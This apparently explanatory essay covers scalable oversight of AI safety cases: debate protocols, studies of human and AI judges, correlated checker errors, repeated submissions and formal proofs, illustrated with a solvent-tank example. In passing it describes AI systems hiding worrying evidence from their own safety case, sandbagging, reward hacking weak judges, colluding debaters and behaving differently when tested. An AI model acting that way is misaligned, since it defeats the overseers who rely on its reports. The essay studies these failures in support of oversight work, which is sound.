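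Another method is to split a claim into parts small enough to check. The claim that a burst tank can't pollute the river might become separate claims about the alarm, the wall around the tanks and the drain. But Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) warn in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that the same term could be defined differently in different parts. If "leak" means a burst tank in the claim about the alarm and a slow drip in the claim about the wall, both claims can be true while the conclusion is false.

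Debate adds an opponent that chooses which part of a safety case to examine. Suppose an AI system has written the safety case for the solvent plant, and two AI debaters argue about one claim in it.

1. The defender claims that if any tank bursts, no solvent will reach the river. It gives three reasons: the wall around the tanks can hold more than the largest tank, the drain stays shut, and the ground inside the wall is sealed.
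2. The critic accepts the points about the drain and the ground but attacks the one about the wall. The wall can hold 120 cubic metres and the largest tank contains 100, but a storm can leave 30 cubic metres of rainwater inside the wall. That leaves room for only 90.
3. The defender replies that a pump removes the rainwater.
4. The critic answers that the pump needs mains electricity, which another chapter assumes will fail in a storm.
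5. The defender says the pump has a backup generator. The critic denies it.
6. The human judge opens the wiring diagram and looks for a line from the generator to the pump. If there is none, ten cubic metres of solvent and rainwater could spill over the wall, and the claim fails.

The judge has settled the matter using one diagram and some subtraction. If the diagram shows a generator, the defender wins, but this supports the whole claim only if the critic chose its best objection. Buhl and colleagues compare a debate to a game of Go, which follows one path through a huge tree of possible moves but still gives evidence about which player is better. A game between beginners would give much less evidence about which moves were best. Similarly, if the critic never considered rain, the judge would learn nothing about it from the debate.

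*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that AI systems work together, rather than compete, to reduce their disagreement to simple points that a weaker judge can verify. In the tank example, they would try to reach the wiring diagram without first competing to persuade the judge. This could help if judges are easily swayed by how debaters argue.

### Do people judge better with this help?

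In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant answered questions much better than either the people or the AI alone. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who went beyond one exchange with the AI were less likely to be right. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from people using their own answer when they knew it and trusting the AI when they didn't. This strategy helps only while people know things the AI doesn't, and it gives them no way to recognise the AI's mistakes.

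Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on subjects most people know little about, such as contract law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. In one, 192 people answered two-choice questions after consulting an AI model that they knew was usually right. They got 71 percent right, while the model alone got 75 percent, so they would have done better by copying its answers.

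Half of these participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the AI got wrong. This result is encouraging for debate, because a reviewer of a safety case most needs help when the case is wrong.

In the other experiment, 106 paid freelancers saw GPT-4's answer to each of 48 questions and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Those who also received a list of AI-written questions to look into got 73 percent right, and those without the list got 74 percent. Ten people who worked without any AI also got 73 percent.

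The freelancers' research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. A reviewer who has read that the wall is big enough might confirm that its capacity is 120 cubic metres and feel surer of the conclusion without thinking about rain. This problem would be hard to avoid, because anyone who signs a safety case knows what it concludes before checking it.

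Debate could counter the bias by presenting the opposing argument. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested this with weak AI models as judges and stronger ones as advisers and debaters. Recchia and colleagues report that when the stronger model chose which answer to defend, adding an opponent gave no consistent advantage overall. With an opponent, the judges did better when the stronger model had chosen wrongly and worse when it had chosen correctly. That trade may be worthwhile for a safety case, since passing an unsafe system usually does more harm than questioning a safe one for another week.

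*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about human judges. It reports experiments with 507 people on claims about unfamiliar science and technology. About half started with a false belief about the topic. In the main test of debate, people read an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In a separate test, people questioned a single AI adviser that argued for either the right or the wrong answer, and their accuracy did not improve.

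Debate clearly helped these judges, but guessing would have given 50 percent accuracy. The judges who were most confident after a debate did better, at about 75 percent. Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight for confident ones, gave 65.3 percent. Discussing the debate in a group added nothing, so an organisation that uses several judges should probably collect their verdicts before they talk.

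An adviser that argues for the wrong answer half the time is also a weak baseline. A company would more likely use a model that gives its own best answer and is usually right. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had helped people do better than they did with only such a model's advice. Carro and colleagues did not make that comparison.

Judges also respond to things unrelated to the truth, such as presentation and speaking order. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories. Changing how one side presented its case, without changing the story, moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because the researchers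 kept only changes that had swayed at least one AI judge. People chose the real culprit 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second.

People who explained their verdict by citing physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for people who gave other explanations. Those who cited evidence may have been more careful readers. Still, the result is a reason to end a debate with something the judge can look at, such as a wiring diagram, rather than a closing speech.

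### AI judges and the limits of weak checkers

People could not judge a debate about every claim in 5,000 pages, so a company might have AI judge most of the debates. Debate has helped some AI judges and not others. In Carro's experiments, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though that drop could be due to chance.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how far a weaker AI can fall behind and still oversee a stronger one. They treated oversight as a game and gave each player an Elo rating, the kind of score that chess players have. The checker's chance of winning depends on how far its rating in that game falls below its opponent's:

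Chance that the checker wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

A checker wins half the time against an equally rated opponent and about 9 percent of the time against one rated 400 points higher. An AI's rating in a particular game may differ from its general ability. In Engels and colleagues' model, skill at a game stays flat until the player is capable enough to understand it, then rises linearly with general ability, and levels off when the player can't improve further.

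They fitted this model to results from debate and three other games in which one AI tried to deceive another. They also allowed for a chain of checkers, each overseeing a slightly stronger model. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7 percent of the time in debate and between 9.4 and 13.5 percent in the other games. A judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, so the debate figure is close to chance.

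A more hopeful finding was that more capable judges judged debates better, and debaters did not become harder to judge as they became more capable. Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions did not get harder. The better judges may have known more of the answers, which would not help them with a safety case that goes beyond what they know.

AI checkers also struggle with the kind of reasoning a safety case contains. *Tampered ML* (2026) gave leading models pairs of research designs that differed by a single planted flaw. The models missed many flaws, and the order of the designs affected their choices. Reviewing a real safety case is harder because there is no flawless copy to compare it with.

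### A safety case that depends on debate

Debate can also be part of the evidence in a safety case. Buhl and colleagues sketched an argument for the safety of a hypothetical AI system that does research inside an AI company. The company would train the system through debates and reward it for winning. The argument makes four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to debate about as well as it can.
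2. A system that debates this well gives wrong answers only rarely.
3. The error rate stays low in use, because the company keeps training the system on new debates.
4. The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm in the setting where the company uses the system.

To support the claim about training, the company must show that the system did not hold back strong arguments that would have won it more reward. Buhl and colleagues have ideas for showing this but don't yet know how to do it reliably.

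The claim about wrong answers depends on honesty being the best strategy in the debates. The main threat is an argument with a flaw that neither debater can find in any realistic amount of time. For example, if one step is wrong in a 2,000-step calculation of the river's flow, the critic may be sure that the result is false but unable to find the bad step. Buhl and colleagues hoped that a newer form of debate would make such arguments a losing strategy. In it, one AI breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true.

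That claim also assumes that human judges make no large systematic errors. Random mistakes should cancel out over many debates, but a shared preference for whichever side speaks first would not. The experiments by Liu and Recchia cast doubt on this assumption, at least for untrained judges.

The claim about harm limits the argument to settings where a few errors don't matter much. A wrong answer might waste a week of research at an AI company, but one about a reactor's cooling system could cause a disaster. Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong case from their sketch. The sketch is still useful because it shows what evidence is missing and lets critics challenge each claim separately.

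### When the system writes its own case

A company might ask its newest model to write the safety case for that same model, because no other model or employee could do it as well. If the model had aims its developers did not intend, it could have a reason to leave out the most worrying evidence.

Using a copy of the model as the critic would not solve this, because the copy would probably have the same aims and gaps in knowledge. Carro and colleagues used one model for both debaters, and Engels and colleagues set aside the possibility that debaters would cooperate to mislead the judge. A model from another developer would be less likely to share the aims of the model that wrote the safety case.

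The evidence behind the case may be weak too. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI models now more often distinguish between tests and real use, which makes safety testing less reliable. Suppose a safety case cites 10,000 tests in which the model behaved well. Debaters can argue about what those results imply, but somebody has to collect different evidence to establish how the model behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested.

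### Drafters and checkers that make the same mistakes

A checker from another developer may still share the author's errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim:

Chance that both accept it = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are each checker's chance of accepting a false claim, and *ρ* measures how closely their errors are related. Suppose the first checker accepts 10 percent of false claims and the second accepts 5 percent. If their errors are unrelated, both accept five out of every 1,000 false claims. If the first checker also makes every error the second makes, both accept 50. With a *ρ* of 0.3, close to the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured, both accept about 25.

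One study tested 15 models on true and false claims, partly by reading the models' judgments from their internal activity. With one such method, pairing models from different families lowered *ρ* from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another method it rose slightly. A company choosing a second checker should therefore consider its accuracy before whether it comes from a different family.

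Progress in AI may make the problem worse. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that mistakes were more similar among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. Using a different type of AI judge may not help much, since the two types compared in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tended to be wrong in the same places.

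Larger panels of AI judges add little. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three judges was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study in which nine leading models provided about as much independent information as two separate votes. An official should therefore give much less weight to nine AI reviewers' approval of a safety case than to approval from nine engineers who worked separately.

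A company can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answer. It can ask two checkers whether the wall holds more than the largest tank, and then separately whether it holds less. If both say yes to both questions, they must have made an error in common. But if the wall holds less and both consistently say it holds more, the test finds nothing, so passing it doesn't show that the checkers are reliable.

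### Revising a draft until it passes

Suppose a reviewer passes a flawed draft 10 percent of the time. If a company submits ten flawed drafts and the reviewer judges each one independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. This can happen even if the company doesn't intend to cheat, because after each rejection someone may ask the AI for a better version and get clearer prose with the same flaw.

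Real attempts are rarely independent. A reviewer who has spotted the rainwater problem once will probably look for it again. But the flaws that survive repeated revision tend to be ones this reviewer misses.

A related effect appears when developers train an AI to satisfy a weaker one. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker judge accepted its answer. After a while, the judge accepted more and more answers while fewer of them were correct. When the researchers added a critic, accuracy peaked slightly higher, at about 75 percent instead of 73, and held up for much longer. They had to limit the critic's length because it otherwise learned to win almost every debate. A company that revises one document makes far fewer attempts than a training run does, but it is also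 under pressure to produce what the reviewer will accept, whether or not it is correct.

Buhl and colleagues suggest a stricter rule for important documents, under which the company uses a document only if it passes every one of several debates. If three independent checks each pass a flawed draft 10 percent of the time, the chance of passing all three is 0.1 percent on one attempt and about 1 percent over ten attempts. If all three checks have the same blind spot, however, the chance over ten attempts returns to 65 percent. The rule also rejects more sound drafts. Three independent checks that each wrongly reject 10 percent of sound drafts will together reject about 27 percent.

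The same arithmetic applies to a series of reports. Engels and colleagues use it to estimate how long oversight would last if every round carried some risk of failure. If a company holds a review every six months, and each review has a 5 percent chance of missing a serious danger, the chance of getting through five years without a miss is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent.

A signer should at least know how many versions preceded the one they are asked to sign, and what changed after each rejection. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI researchers for using safety cases to justify systems they have already developed, whereas established industries use them to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. Another submission is a good sign if the reviewer's objection about rain led the company to build a higher wall, but the plant is no safer if the company only wrote a more persuasive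 paragraph about the existing wall.

### What a computer can prove

People can check some parts of a safety case without trusting its author or an AI judge. In a formal proof, every step must follow from stated assumptions by fixed rules, and an ordinary computer program can check that it does. The check works even if the author was careless, biased or the system under assessment. An AI could write a proof with a million steps, and people would need to read only the assumptions and the conclusion.

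The difficulty lies in those assumptions, because they connect the proof to the world.

| Part of the safety case | What a computer can verify | What people still have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Space inside the wall | 120 − 30 = 90, which is less than 100 | Whether more than 30 cubic metres of rain could collect |
| Pump software | The software always starts the pump when the sensor reports high water | Whether the sensor works and is in the right place |
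| Forecast of a spill | The program solved its equations correctly | Whether the equations and measurements fit this river |
| An AI model's test results | The stated error rate matches the recorded answers | Whether the tests resemble real use |

AI systems can now solve some very hard mathematical problems. Liu and colleagues mention OpenAI's September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. But even a correct proof about those equations can't establish physical facts about a site, such as the depth of the river beside the plant.

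Buhl and colleagues' sketch contains both kinds of claim. They want a mathematical proof that their form of debate closely matches the result of examining every possible argument and counterargument. They propose trial debates to show that human judges are good enough, since no proof could establish that. They also leave the evidence for some claims blank because they don't yet know what would support them. A safety case that marked the mathematics as proved but included little about the judges would look much stronger than it was.

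A reviewer who can rely on a computer for the calculations should use the time saved to check the assumptions. An AI system can help list them, but it may leave some out. For example, the assumption that the sensor works is easy to overlook because the proof about the software remains valid even if the sensor is broken.

### Has a person who relies on an AI checker reviewed anything?

Bodkin and colleagues would say AI can help only if the person also understands the work. They call approval of AI-written output without comprehension "meaningless". They quote an OpenAI researcher who wrote that staff now have little choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another copy produced. If a person signs whenever the checker reports no problems and refuses whenever it reports one, the checker's report alone determines the decision.

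The argument that AI can help starts from the fact that nobody checks everything personally. Engineers use calculators and rely on test results from laboratories they have never visited. The judge in the tank debate relied on AI to find the dispute, but then opened the wiring diagram, saw that the pump had no generator and understood why this mattered. The judge could explain the rejection to the company without mentioning the AI. Someone who had spent the same hour skimming the safety case would probably have learned less about whether the tank was safe.

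The second answer is right about that judge, and the first is right about someone who reads only the verdict. A comprehension audit could distinguish these two people. But even a judge who passes the audit has reviewed only the part of the case that the debate covered. If the critic had never mentioned rain, the same judge might have spent the hour studying the drain, found it properly shut, and approved a wall that would overflow in a storm.
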